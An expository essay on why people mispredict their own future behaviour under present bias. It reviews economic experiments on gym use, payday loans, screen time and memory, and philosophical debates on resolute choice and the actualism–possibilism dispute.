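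A tiny bonus, like the 20 pence that Cerrone and colleagues offered, avoids this problem but gives people little reason to think carefully. Allcott and colleagues avoided the problem by paying payday borrowers no bonus.

Augenblick and Rabin found that the size of the bonus for accuracy had no detectable effect on forecasts, and Fedyk's results were similar with and without a bonus. If participants had been stating goals instead of expectations, paying them for accuracy should have lowered their forecasts, so these results suggest that they believed what they said. The evidence is not conclusive, because a bonus could also raise the forecasts of sophisticated people who wanted a commitment, and this could cancel out a drop among people who were stating goals.

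Making a forecast can change behaviour even when no money depends on it. *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy* (Spangenberg and Greenwald, 1999) reviewed experiments in which researchers asked people whether they would do something, and found that asking often made them more likely to do it, with a moderate effect size. A researcher who asks for a forecast and then checks it may therefore underestimate how wrong the person would have been if asking had not changed their behaviour.

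### Beliefs that motivate

Some optimistic beliefs may persist because they help people do what they had planned. Bénabou and Tirole proposed such a theory in 2002, combining present bias with uncertainty about one's own abilities. Suppose a task takes a woman 10 units of effort now and brings her a benefit of 20 later if she succeeds. With a β of 0.6, she values that benefit at 12 when it is time to start, so she will start only if she thinks her chance of success is at least 83 percent. In advance, she would want to start if her chance were 50 percent or more. If she remembers a past failure that leads her to put her chance at 70 percent, she won't start, and her earlier self would have preferred her to forget it.

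In the theory, she can also fool herself only so far, because she knows that she tends to forget failures. Suppose her chance is 90 percent if she has never failed and 70 percent if she has. If three quarters of people in her position have never failed, someone with no memory of failure should put her chance at 85 percent, so she starts. If only half have never failed, she should put it at 80 percent, and she doesn't start even if she has never failed, so selective memory does harm in this case. People who forget in this way are still right on average, unlike the naive people in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model.

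In *Beliefs as a Means of Self-Control*, König, Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Weizsäcker (2018) suggest a cruder mechanism, in which a part of the mind that has no present bias exaggerates the benefit of effort without the person's knowledge. A student with a β of 0.5 studies half as much as she would have wanted to beforehand. If she believed that each hour of study was worth twice its true value, she would study the right amount. König and colleagues assume that self-deception is mentally taxing, so she exaggerates by less than this. Their model predicts that she will exaggerate more as the exam approaches and stop once it is over. She need not know that she is present-biased, and a student with a β of 1 would not exaggerate at all.

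To test this, they surveyed students in a first-semester microeconomics course at Humboldt University in Berlin six times between December 2015 and May 2016. The students estimated how many points they would get if they studied for 20 hours in the two weeks before the exam, and how many if they studied for 40. The difference measured how useful the students thought the extra 20 hours would be. Some students took the exam in February and others in April, so the researchers could compare students who had attended the same classes but had different amounts of time left before their exam.

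The main analysis covers 84 students, 60 of whom took the earlier exam. Just before their own exam, students estimated the gain from the extra hours to be about 3 percentage points higher than the other group did. A typical estimate was about 15 points. After the exam, their estimate fell by about 3 points relative to the other group's. The researchers paid students for completing the survey and not for accuracy, so students could have answered carelessly, but carelessness would not produce a rise and fall that followed two separate exam dates.

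The evidence is still thin. For the February exam alone, neither the rise nor the fall in the average was statistically significant, and students chose their own exam date. The average may instead have fallen because students who studied too little like to think afterwards that more work would have made little difference. The exaggeration also can't have done much to solve the students' problem. Each additional point that a student thought the extra hours would bring was associated with about 0.4 more hours of expected or reported study, so a rise of 3 points would correspond to little more than an hour. Students still studied an average of 4.8 hours less than they had predicted shortly before the exam.

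A motivating belief of this kind is about what the work will achieve, whereas believing that one will be patient may reduce motivation. A student who thinks studying will help her has a reason to start today, but one who is sure she will study tomorrow has an excuse to wait. So although some optimism is useful, an optimistic self-forecast may not be.

### Plans that are neither beliefs nor wishes

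A person may also say "three times a week" because saying it, or writing it down, makes her more likely to go. In *Beyond Beta-Delta*, Beshears, Milkman and Schwartzstein point out that economists usually treat a plan as either what a person would most like to do or what she expects to do, and argue that it may be neither. When researchers prompt people to decide when, where and how they will get a flu shot or vote, more of them do it, although the prompts do not change the costs or benefits. Planning leads people to sort out practical problems such as childcare and helps them remember.

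Suppose a woman writes "gym, 6 p.m." in her diary for Monday, Wednesday and Friday. She expects to miss one session in three, but she writes down all three because the entries remind her to go. A researcher who read the diary as a forecast would conclude that she overestimates her attendance by 50 percent, though her expectation is accurate. Beshears and colleagues also warn that asking someone for her plan may change it, or lead her to make one for the first time.

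Plans can also be self-fulfilling for less sensible reasons. In one of their examples, a person who has arbitrarily planned to order chicken may choose it over fish because she is reluctant to change her plan. But people use plans and reminders less than they could. *Good Intentions, Optimistic Self-Predictions, and Missed Opportunities* (2010) attributes this to the reliance on intentions that Koehler and Poon described. Someone who is sure her determination will be enough sees little reason to arrange a reminder.

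### Can it be rational to expect success against the odds?

Suppose only one in five people who resolve to quit smoking succeeds, and a smoker who knows this resolves to quit. If she believes she will succeed, she seems to be ignoring the evidence, but if she doesn't believe it, her resolution hardly seems serious. The philosopher Berislav Marušić thinks many of our most important decisions and promises raise this problem. Marušić (2015), *Evidence and agency*, argues that if something is important to a person, she can rationally believe she will do it even though the evidence makes failure likely.

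Marušić's argument depends on the difference between what happens to a person and what she does. In *Agency and Evidence*, he and Schwenkler discuss someone who is thinking of running a marathon that allots its places by lottery. Whether she gets a place is not up to her, so she should go by the odds. Whether she trains for it is up to her, and if she answers that question only by looking up how many people give up, she has replaced a decision with a prediction. In *Promising against the Evidence*, Marušić concludes that when an action is up to us, our reasons for doing it partly settle whether it is rational to believe that we will. An action is still up to us when it is difficult, he told 3:AM Magazine, but not when it is impossible.

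Brinkerhoff (2021), in *The Promising Puzzle*, disagrees that we may go against the evidence. She considers promises that do so morally problematic, but thinks they are rarer than they seem, because a person's evidence often does support the belief that she will succeed where many others, or she herself, have failed. The smoker may know things about her own situation that the one-in-five figure leaves out. Because Brinkerhoff's view keeps belief tied to evidence, it does not support optimism in a smoker who has looked honestly at her own case and still finds the odds poor.

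*Hope*, an article on the same puzzle, rejects the assumption that a serious decision requires belief. The smoker can hope to quit, and hope can give her reason to throw away her cigarettes and avoid friends who smoke. The philosopher Paul has argued, together with Jennifer Morton, that optimism can help justify pursuing difficult goals. But Paul also stresses its limits, since people often have to decide when their evidence does not entitle them to be optimistic.

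Marušić and the economists disagree about whether next month's choice is up to the person making the resolution now. In the β-δ model it isn't, because she cannot control her later self's choice and can only predict or restrict it. Marušić treats her as a single agent who can settle the matter by deciding. If he is right, some people with a β̂ of 1 are not reasoning badly. But their forecasts would be no more accurate, and a gym contract costs the same whether or not the buyer's optimism was rational. Hope has an advantage over belief here, because a woman can resolve wholeheartedly to go three times a week and still buy the ten-visit pass.

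### How to tell a forecast from an aspiration

The simplest check is to ask people for both an ideal and a forecast. If a person gives the same number for an ideal week and for next week, her forecast is probably an aspiration, or a belief she formed by imagining that everything goes well. Some gym studies have asked for goals and forecasts separately for this reason.

A forecast should also change with her circumstances, not just with how much she wants the result. She can answer again for a week with an exam in it, or for a week in which a friend will pick her up from home. If she says three visits every time, she is stating a standard rather than a prediction. Asking for a probability also helps, although the hardware shoppers show that people can claim complete certainty and mean it.

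How a person acts on her forecast is better evidence that she believes it than how confidently she states it. Someone who predicts three gym visits a week but buys single passes doesn't seem to rely on her forecast. Someone who pays a flat fee probably does, unless she chose it to encourage herself. The forecast should also be about something she expects to face. In Armor and Sackett's experiments, reported in *Accuracy, Error, and Bias in Predictions for Real Versus Hypothetical Events*, people who did not expect to do a task greatly overestimated how well they would do it, and their predictions were unrelated to their performance.

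Finally, someone else can make the forecast. An article in The Psychologist describes a study in which strangers received five pieces of information about a person's view of an election and predicted whether that person would vote. Their predictions correlated 0.48 with actual voting, compared with 0.51 for people's predictions about themselves. When an action matters to someone, people who know them well can predict it better than they can themselves. If a woman says she will go to the gym three times a week and her flatmate says once, the woman's forecast is more likely to describe what she hopes for.

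## Why does experience not always correct the error?

To learn from a lapse, a person has to remember it, blame it on the right cause and draw the right conclusion about next time, and any of these steps can go wrong. After a year of planning three gym visits a week and making one, a woman would be nearly right if she forecast that next month would be like last month. Yet the members in Carrera's gym experiment, who had belonged to the gym for more than two and a half years on average, expected far more visits than they made. Experienced payday borrowers, by contrast, predicted quite accurately whether they would borrow again.

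### Learning from last week's work

In *Learning about One's Self*, Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann (2019) tested the last step, whether people draw the right conclusion from what they have just done. In June 2018 they had 187 participants in Munich do tedious computer work on two days in consecutive weeks. Each screen showed 40 sliders to move to given positions and took about three and a half minutes. Participants could complete up to 40 screens and stop whenever they liked, and the pay for each extra batch of five screens fell from €5 to 10 cents.

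A few days before each work day, participants said how many screens they wanted to commit to and how likely they were to do at least 20. Each time, the computer held a random 5 percent of them to their commitment. The table covers the 168 people who were free to choose on both days.

| | Wanted to commit to at least 20 screens | Average forecast of doing at least 20 | Did at least 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
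| First work day | 70.2% | 63.9% | 53.6% |
| Second work day | 58.3% | 53.7% | 43.5% |

On both days, participants' forecasts fell between what they wanted to do and what they did, so they were partially naive. They could have learned from the first day, since 73 percent of those who did at least 20 screens that day did so again on the second, compared with 9 percent of the others.

Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann compared how participants revised their beliefs with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief from new evidence. Before the first work day, participants put their chance of doing at least 20 screens on the second day at 61.4 percent, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. People who did that many on the second day were about 3.6 times as likely as the others to have done so on the first. Someone who did at least 20 screens on the first day should therefore multiply the initial odds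 by 3.6, which gives about 5.7 to 1, or 85 percent. Participants said 83.6 percent. For those who did fewer than 20 on the first day, Bayes' rule gives 16.9 percent, and participants said 19.2 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Correct updating does not produce correct forecasts if a person starts out too optimistic. After the first day, participants still overestimated their chance of doing at least 20 screens by about ten percentage points, as much as before, partly because they did less work on the second day. The published version of *Learning About One's Self* (2022) concludes that this kind of updating would eliminate naivete in the long run. But the experiment had only one round of learning, and participants made their second forecast just two days after working.

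On the second day, 80 of the 168 participants switched from the slider task to counting zeros in tables of ones and zeros. Their first day was a weaker guide to this new task, but they adjusted their beliefs about as well as those who stayed with the sliders. Their learning therefore carried over, though only from one dull screen task to another with the same pay.

Participants did not expect to learn this much. Those who did little work on the first day had earlier put their chance of a good second day at 37 percent. Their advance answers implied that a bad first day would lower this to 30 percent, but their estimate fell to 18. Overall, participants' forecasts improved about eight times as much as they had anticipated. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann point out that someone who expects to learn little from trying something out has little reason to do so. She may buy a long gym membership at once,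 even though paying by the visit for a month would have shown her how often she goes.

### Remembering visits and forgetting absences

In *Biased Memory and Perceptions of Self-Control*, Sial, Sydnor and Taubinsky (2024) analysed a question from Carrera's gym experiment that earlier work had left aside. Before making any forecasts, 1,242 gym members estimated on how many of the past 100 days they had gone to the gym. On average they remembered going on 32 percent of days, but the entry records showed 23 percent. A little over a third were within five percentage points of their recorded attendance, and 90 percent of the rest guessed too high.

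Members' estimates rose almost one for one with their true number of visits, so they must have remembered nearly all the days they went. The overestimate therefore came from absences they had forgotten, some of which they counted as visits. Sial and colleagues calculate that members were at least 19 percentage points more likely to remember a visit than an absence. People may prefer to remember their successes, or a visit may be easier to remember because something happened.

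This kind of forgetting can keep a person too optimistic no matter how much experience she has. Suppose a woman goes to the gym one day in four, and remembers every visit but only half of her absences. Over 80 days she will remember 20 visits and 30 absences, and have no memory of the other 30 days. If she thinks she forgets both kinds of day equally often, she will conclude that she goes on 20 days out of 50, or 40 percent of the time, and that she probably went on 12 of the days she can't remember. Another 80 days will give her the same proportions, so she will still forecast 40 percent for the next month.

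Members who overestimated their past attendance more also overestimated their future attendance more, by about three percentage points for every ten points of memory error. Their forecasts were also closer to their goals. The average member's goal was 12 points above her forecast, and this gap was about 0.7 points smaller for every ten points of memory error. Members with above-median memory error would pay only $0.97 to get themselves to make one more visit, compared with $2.53 for the others. Sial and colleagues estimate that the two groups were equally present-biased, but that members with above-median memory error foresaw about 25 percent of their bias and the others about 50 percent.

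These correlations do not show that bad memory causes naivete. Optimism could also cause the memory error, because a woman who is sure she goes often will assume that she went on most of the days she has forgotten. In the example above, the errors about past and future attendance are equal, but members who received no payment overestimated their future attendance by 15 percentage points, while the average error about the past was 9 points. Either members were still learning, or something besides memory made them optimistic.

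Poor memory does not seem to be the whole problem. When Carrera's team showed some members a graph of 20 weeks of their past visits, the graph alone did not change their forecasts. Forecasts fell only when the team added the averaging exercise and the warning about earlier participants' optimism. Even then, the members with the worst memories did not improve more than the rest. In an earlier version of the paper, Sial, Sydnor and Taubinsky (2023) suggest that members may have ignored unwelcome information, thought they had nothing to learn from the graph, or found it hard to interpret.

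*Remembering past present biases* (Bakó, Ertl and Kiss, 2026) found a similar pattern in choices about money. Present-biased participants remembered their earlier choices less accurately than time-consistent participants did. According to Corvinus University's *We misremember our past decisions to seem more disciplined* (2026), participants had chosen between about €25 in two weeks and a sum in four weeks that grew from one question to the next. The present-biased participants later remembered switching to the four-week payment at a smaller sum than they actually had. Choices about money are a poor measure of present bias, though, so the finding may be more about how people remember impatient answers than how they remember lapses in self-control.

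### Blaming the cigarettes

People may remember every lapse and still misunderstand why it happened. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2025), in *Misinterpreting Yourself*, model a person who remembers what she did but not exactly why, and who never doubts her own patience. If she smokes more than she predicted, she concludes that cigarettes must do more for her than she thought, perhaps by helping her concentrate or socialise, rather than that she is more present-biased than she thought.

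In a simplified version of their model, the number of cigarettes a woman smokes each day equals the benefit she sees in them minus the harm as it feels to her. The true benefit is 24 and the later harm is 20. Her β is 0.5, so the harm feels like 10 when she lights up, but she believes her β is 0.8, so she thinks it feels like 16. The benefit she sees on any day is the average of the benefit she feels that day, 24, and the benefit she has come to believe cigarettes have in general.

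At first she believes the benefit is 24, so she expects to smoke 24 − 16 = 8 a day, but she smokes 24 − 10 = 14. Looking back, she thinks she allowed 16 for the harm, so she infers that the benefit was 14 + 16 = 30. She raises her estimate to 27, halfway between 24 and 30, and smokes 17. The table shows her later revisions.

| | Benefit she believes in | Cigarettes she expects to smoke | Cigarettes she smokes |
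|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 24 | 8 | 14 |
| After one revision | 30 | 14 | 17 |
| After two revisions | 33 | 17 | 18.5 |
| In the end | 36 | 20 | 20 |

Experience has made her forecast perfectly accurate, and she is worse off. A sophisticated woman with the same β would go on smoking 14 a day, but the naive one ends up at 20, which is too many even by her impatient self's standards. Heidhues and colleagues call this apparent sophistication, because a researcher who only compared her forecasts with her behavior would conclude that she understood herself.

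Her mistake shows when something changes, such as when she reads new evidence that the harm is 30, not 20. She expects to cut down from 20 cigarettes to 12 but cuts down only to 15. She explains this by deciding that cigarettes must be even more useful than she had thought, and drifts back up to 18. A sophisticated woman would have gone from 14 to 9 and stayed there. The same mistake could lead a smoker to expect that she will quit once a stressful project at work ends, or a dieter to blame each failure on the particular diet and expect the next one to work. People do not have to make such excuses for others, which may partly explain why Fedyk's participants expected present bias in other people but not in themselves.

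Some evidence fits this account. Heidhues and colleagues cite surveys in which smokers were more likely than ex-smokers to believe both that smoking helps with concentration or relaxation and that other activities are just as risky. These beliefs are logically unrelated but tend to occur together, as they would if smokers used both to explain their habit. But smokers might have held these beliefs before they started.

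The payday loan results also fit this explanation. Experienced borrowers in Indiana forecast their usual borrowing well but greatly overestimated how much a $100 bonus would change it. As a borrower learns about her own present bias, her β̂ should fall towards her true β. In one set of estimates, β̂ was only slightly lower among experienced borrowers than among new ones (0.86 compared with 0.92), while the measured β was higher (0.86 compared with 0.73). Heidhues and colleagues' model predicts this, because an experienced borrower who has convinced herself that she needs the loans looks more patient than she is. But the estimates are imprecise, the two groups were different people, and Heidhues and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested directly for apparent sophistication.

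The Munich experiment is harder to interpret. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann argue that participants learned about their self-control, because after the first work day their forecasts followed their own behavior more closely, even among people who wanted to commit to the same amount of work. Heidhues and colleagues reply that there is stronger evidence that participants learned how unpleasant the work was. The share who wanted to commit to at least 20 screens fell by 12 percentage points, as it would if people had found the work worse than they expected. Changing the task from sliders to counting zeros does not rule out this explanation, because a person who has decided that she hates screen work will also expect to do less of the new task.

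### When commitment stops the learning

A person can also stop getting evidence about her self-control because she has taken precautions. Ali (2011) studied someone who learns about her temptations and uses this to decide how tightly to bind herself. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann note that a fully naive person in this theory should not stay naive, because she sees no need for commitment and so keeps discovering that she gives in. But once she knows enough to commit herself, she no longer sees what she would have done otherwise.

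Suppose a woman works on a report every Sunday evening. If she gives in and picks up her phone, she loses 10 units of well-being. She can prevent this by locking the phone away, but then she loses 2 units because she may miss calls. She will therefore lock it away only if she thinks the chance of giving in is above 20 percent. The true chance is 50 percent, but she starts out believing it is 10 percent, so she leaves the phone on her desk. After several bad Sundays she raises her estimate to 25 percent and starts locking the phone away. She then gets no more evidence of how often she would give in, and she may go on believing 25 percent for the rest of her life.

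This mistake does her no harm while she has the lock, but it matters on an evening when she can't use the lock, or if she has to decide how much to pay for a better one. Someone who is too pessimistic can also reason correctly from what she has seen and stay mistaken. A woman who would give in only one Sunday in ten, but believes she would give in on three, will lock her phone away from the start and never find out that she didn't need to.

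This cannot explain why gym members stay optimistic, since most of them have not bound themselves to anything. They may put off learning about themselves. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann mention a theory by Christensen and Murooka in which such learning takes effort now and brings benefits later, so a naive person can postpone it forever, just as she postpones the report.

### Forecasting phone use again and again

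People often use their phones more than they intended. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and installed an app on their phones that recorded their screen time. They focused on web browsers, YouTube and four social media apps. Participants completed four surveys, three weeks apart, and forecast their future use. Before each forecast, the researchers reminded them of their recent use of these apps.

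The group that received no treatment underestimated its future use in every survey, so repeated forecasting did not remove the error. The error was small, averaging 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4 percent. Use was fairly steady, so participants would have forecast more accurately by repeating the figure for past use in their reminder.

Participants had a self-control problem, and they seem to have foreseen most of it. Some could set daily time limits on their apps, and 78 percent of this group set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the experiment ended. The limits cut the group's use by an average of 22 minutes a day. A fully naive person expects to use her phone only as much as she would like to, so she should have underestimated her use by about 22 minutes, but participants underestimated theirs by only six. On average, participants gave up $4.20 for three weeks' access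 to the limits.

They also understood how an incentive would affect them. Another group earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks, and used the apps 56 minutes less a day. They still used them 19 minutes less a day in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. They had predicted these lasting effects well. This is some evidence against apparent sophistication, because the apparently sophisticated smoker described by Heidhues and colleagues predicts her usual behavior but not her response to a change.

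People who join a study of their own screen time may be unusually aware of it. In a later policy brief, also called *Digital addiction* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song add that their surveys guided participants through setting the limits. They also note that short-video feeds have become much more popular since 2020, and say they do not know whether people are equally realistic about those feeds.

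### Where experience helps and where it doesn't

| Setting | Evidence people had before forecasting | Error in the average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Phone use | Constant use, and a reminder of recent totals | About 4% too low |
| Payday loans, experienced borrowers | A fee or a repayment every payday | Close to zero |
| Payday loans, newer borrowers | At most three loans in six months | 20 points too low |
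| Slider work, second day | One day's work, two days earlier | 10 points too high |
| Gym visits | Months or years of visits, mostly from memory | 15 points too high |

Frequent practice is not enough to correct the error, because gym members decide whether to go almost every day and still make it. Their lapses are easy to overlook, since a day without a visit leaves nothing to remember. A borrower who renews a loan, by contrast, usually has to go to a store and pay another fee. The size of a cost may matter less than when people notice it. A gym member who stays away also wastes money, but her monthly fee is the same however often she goes, so no single absence seems to cost her anything.

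Records can show people lapses they didn't notice, but how and when people see the records seems to matter. The phone users saw a recent total just before forecasting the same quantity, and their forecasts were close. The gym members saw a graph covering 20 weeks and had to work out what it meant for the next four. The gym results also suggest that hearing how wrong other people have been can help.

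None of these studies varied how frequent, noticeable or harmful lapses were while keeping everything else the same, so the comparison is only suggestive. The questions also differed in difficulty, since predicting whether one will take out at least one loan in eight weeks is easier than predicting how many times one will exercise.

People make some decisions only a few times in their lives, such as how to write a thesis or when to join a pension plan, so they have almost no chance to learn from repetition. They have to apply what they have learned about themselves in other situations. The slider workers did this when the new task closely resembled the old one, but the experienced borrowers could not do it even for their own loans once a bonus changed the terms.

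## Should a person plan around their own expected lapses?

A person who knows she tends to lapse still has to decide how to plan. A naive chooser follows whichever plan looks best now. A sophisticated chooser picks the best of the plans she will carry out when the time comes. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and keeps to it, even if she later prefers something else.

The economist Peter Hammond (1976), in *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice*, compared naive and sophisticated choice using a potential addict who would most like to try a drug and then stop, but won't be able to stop once she has tried it. The naive person tries the drug, while the sophisticated one abstains. The philosopher Edward McClennen (1990), in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, argued for resolute choice.

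A party has the same structure. Suppose that on Thursday a woman with a β of 0.5 gets an invitation for Friday night. She would get 4 units of pleasure from the party before ten o'clock and another 6 from staying later, but staying late would cause her 11 units of discomfort on Saturday.

| What she does | Total value | How it feels on Thursday | How the rest of it feels at ten on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
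| Stays home | 0 | 0 | |
| Goes and leaves at ten | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Goes and stays late | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The naive woman goes, intending to leave at ten. At ten, she stays because the 6 units of pleasure from staying outweigh Saturday's loss of 11, which she counts at only half its size. She ends up with −1. The sophisticated woman foresees this and stays home, which gives her 0. The resolute woman goes, leaves at ten and gets 4.

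These policies lead to different results only when her preferences change enough to alter her choice. If staying late cost 13 on Saturday, she would want to leave at ten anyway, and all three women would do the same thing. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) gives conditions under which naive and sophisticated choice produce the same plan, which the person then never revises.

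Staying home is safe, but on Thursday the woman would rather go and leave at ten, and at ten on Friday she would still be glad she had come. Sophisticated choice therefore makes her miss an evening that she wants from both points of view, and McClennen's case for resolute choice rests on losses of this kind. She could also avoid the loss by promising a friend a lift home at ten, as long as the promise reduces the evening's value to her by less than 4 units.

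### Can she simply keep to the plan?

In the β-δ model she can't, because at ten she does whatever looks best then, regardless of Thursday's plan. McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier reject this account of rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains their view that a rational person follows the way of deliberating that serves her best overall, even when it requires an action that does not serve her best at the time.

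Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle is an extreme test of whether a person should stick to an earlier plan. A billionaire will pay a woman a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day. She would get the money before it was time to drink, and could keep it either way. If she always does what looks best at the time, she knows she won't drink, so she can't form the intention and doesn't get the money. A resolute person, who sticks to her plans, can form the intention, but she then has to make herself ill for no further gain. Gauthier and McClennen accept that she should drink, which many philosophers find absurd.

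Leaving a party at ten as planned is easier to defend, because it does her some good. Michael Bratman, another philosopher of planning, argues that a person should keep to a plan if nothing is wrong with it, and that if she would later regret giving in, she has a reason not to.

Richard Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) describes how people manage to do this. Holton treats a resolution as an intention formed to hold out against temptations a person expects. Temptation tends to change her judgment as well as her desires, so if she reconsiders at ten whether to leave the party, she will probably conclude that she ought to stay. Holton therefore thinks willpower is largely a matter of not reconsidering. He argues that this can be rational, and he defines weakness of will as being too ready to revise a resolution. Marušić asked whether a person may believe that she will succeed, whereas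 Holton is more concerned with what she does once the temptation arrives. His advice has a drawback, since someone who never reconsiders will leave at ten even when a friend at the party needs her help.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that keeping to a plan is what matters. Suppose a woman takes a break from an important memo to browse the web. No single extra second of browsing will stop her from finishing, but enough of them together will. She has to return to work early enough to finish, but not necessarily when she had planned. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, a person with a long project can allow for some departures from her schedule, as long as she does enough work in the end.

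Whether to rely on resolve also depends on how strong the temptation will be. At ten o'clock the woman prefers staying by only 0.5, so a slight reluctance to break her resolution would be enough to get her home. If the late hours brought 12 units of pleasure but took away 18 on Saturday, she would prefer staying by 3. Leaving at ten would still be the best plan and staying late the worst, but someone whose resolutions usually hold only against small temptations should stay home.

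### Professor Procrastinate

If the woman stays too late, she mostly harms herself. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986) concerns a lapse that affects other people. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and could write the review, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review, second best if he declined and someone less suitable wrote it, and worst if he accepted and wrote nothing.

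Suppose a person could accept a task and do it well, but would put it off if he accepted, which would be worse than declining. Actualists say he should decline, because the value of accepting depends on what he would do afterwards. Possibilists say he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), the two sides can agree about what he is able to do. They disagree about whether his obligations depend on what he would freely choose.

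The main argument for actualism is that a person who acts on the possibilist verdict can bring about the worst outcome. In Holly Smith's earlier version of the case, from 1978, a student needs comments on a paper before a job talk. If Procrastinate declines, she gets mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job. If he accepts, she gets no comments and no job. Possibilists would still say he ought to accept, however much worse the result for the student.

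Christopher Woodard makes a similar point with a case that affects only the person choosing. Smith is afraid of flying and would not board the plane if he bought a ticket. It is hard to believe that he ought to buy one just because boarding would be best for him.

Possibilists reply that Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, but that if he is not going to write it, he ought to decline. They can also agree that a friend should advise him to decline. Fred Feldman compares this to the case of a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to, even though he ought to turn right.

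The main objection to actualism is that it excuses people from duties because of their own bad character. Procrastinate escapes a duty that a more reliable colleague would have. In a more extreme case, actualism implies that a murderer ought to kill one person today if he would otherwise kill ten tomorrow, even though he could easily kill nobody.

Possibilism can also be too lenient. Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson imagine Andy, who will give money to charity tomorrow only if he spends tonight reading a philosopher's arguments for giving. Otherwise he will spend the money on video games. Possibilism permits him to play games tonight because he could still give tomorrow, even though he won't if he plays. Someone who follows possibilism therefore has no reason to take precautions against her own expected lapses.

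Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, accept that Procrastinate ought to say no and also that he ought to say yes and write. He can't do both, but they deny that he must therefore violate a duty. In a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, they point out that if he did say yes and write, it would no longer be true that he would fail to write after saying yes, so he would have had no duty to say no. Their answer implies, oddly, that he ought to say yes and write even though it is false that he ought to say yes.

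### What could he make sure of now?

On an intermediate view called securitism, what Procrastinate should do depends on what he could ensure by making up his mind today. In *Probabilism*, Cohen and Timmerman call a course of action securable for a person if she can now form an intention that would lead her to carry it out.

The answer then depends on why he would fail. Suppose he would accept only to be polite, without meaning to write the review, but would write it if he firmly decided today to do so. Then he ought to accept and write it. If he would put off the review whatever he decided today, he ought to decline. Securitists would therefore have a person plan around only those lapses that a firm decision now would not prevent.

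Douglas Portmore, who developed a version of this view in 2011, adds that the resolve must not depend on attitudes the person ought not to have. Suppose that at two o'clock a person can make sure of eating a healthy dinner at six, instead of pizza, only by convincing himself that his life depends on it. He has no duty to believe something so unreasonable, so at two o'clock he has no duty to eat the healthy dinner.

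Securitism seems to confirm the worry that predicting a lapse excuses it. On this view, if no decision today would get the review written, Procrastinate does all he ought to do by declining, and his unreliability doesn't count against him morally. Critics such as Timmerman and Jean-Paul Vessel object to securitism partly for this reason.

But the excuse covers only the decision he faces today. If he accepts anyway and later sits at his desk with the book, he could start writing then, so he ought to, even though he predicted months ago that he wouldn't. Michael McKinsey limits the excuse differently. In his theory, a person who will not do the best thing she can has a further duty to do the next best. By declining, Procrastinate does his secondary duty but still fails in his primary one, so planning around his weakness doesn't free him of blame for it.

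The opposite worry is that a person who ignores her likely lapses will make promises that harm others. Philosophers mostly take what Procrastinate would do as given, but a real person has to estimate it. Suppose the review is worth 10 if Procrastinate writes it, 6 if somebody else does, and 0 if he accepts and writes nothing. He should accept only if his chance of writing it is above 60 percent. If he is as overconfident as the new gym members, who forecast a 78 percent chance of reaching their target when the true figure was 48 percent, he will accept, sincerely believing that he is helping the editor, and the review will be worth 4.8 on average instead of 6.

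The philosopher Jennie Louise applies the dispute to someone considering committing to a life of sacrifice. A possibilist judges the commitment by the best life that could follow it, and an actualist by the life that would actually follow. Someone who knows she would abandon an ambitious pledge within a year may do more good with a modest one she keeps.

### Whose view decides what counts as a lapse?

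Calling the late night a lapse means favoring the woman's preferences on Thursday over her preferences at ten on Friday. Economists usually do this with the long-run criterion, which evaluates a person's choices as if her β were 1. O'Donoghue and Rabin used it to measure the losses from procrastination. By this criterion the late night is a mistake, since it is worth −1 overall.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, object that people's choices alone do not justify favoring what a person prefers in advance over what she prefers in the moment. One could argue that she judges best from a distance, where temptation does not distort her view, or that she is too intellectual about a pleasure from a distance and appreciates it properly only when it is in front of her. Bernheim and Rangel propose calling one option better than another only if the person never chooses the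 other when both are available.

Suppose a woman with a β of 0.5 and a δ of 1 can have 6 units of pleasure tomorrow or 10 the day after. Today she halves both and prefers the 10. Tomorrow she will compare 6 with 5 and take the 6. The long-run criterion favours the 10. Bernheim and Rangel call neither better, because she would choose the 10 today and the 6 tomorrow. If the later option were 13 units, she would choose it tomorrow as well, since 6.5 is more than 6, and both standards would favour it.

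They prove a general rule for the β-δ model. Plan A is better than plan B only if

u₁ᴬ + βδu₂ᴬ + (βδ)²u₃ᴬ + … > u₁ᴮ + β(δu₂ᴮ + δ²u₃ᴮ + …)

The right side is the usual β-δ value of plan B. The left side applies β again for every further period of delay, which makes the test stricter. In the example, waiting for the 13 scores 0.25 × 13 = 3.25 against 0.5 × 6 = 3 and passes, but waiting for the 10 scores only 2.5 and fails. The person's initial preferences still matter, because a change counts as an improvement only if she would prefer it at the start.

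This caution leaves many questions open. If a period is a day and β is 0.95, a pleasure 30 days away has to be more than four and a half times as large as one today to count as better. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that their standard may settle questions about short-term procrastination but not about retirement. It also gives no grounds for calling the filmgoer's choice a mistake when her foresight led her to use her coupon on the mediocre film, because she chose that film while the best one was still available.

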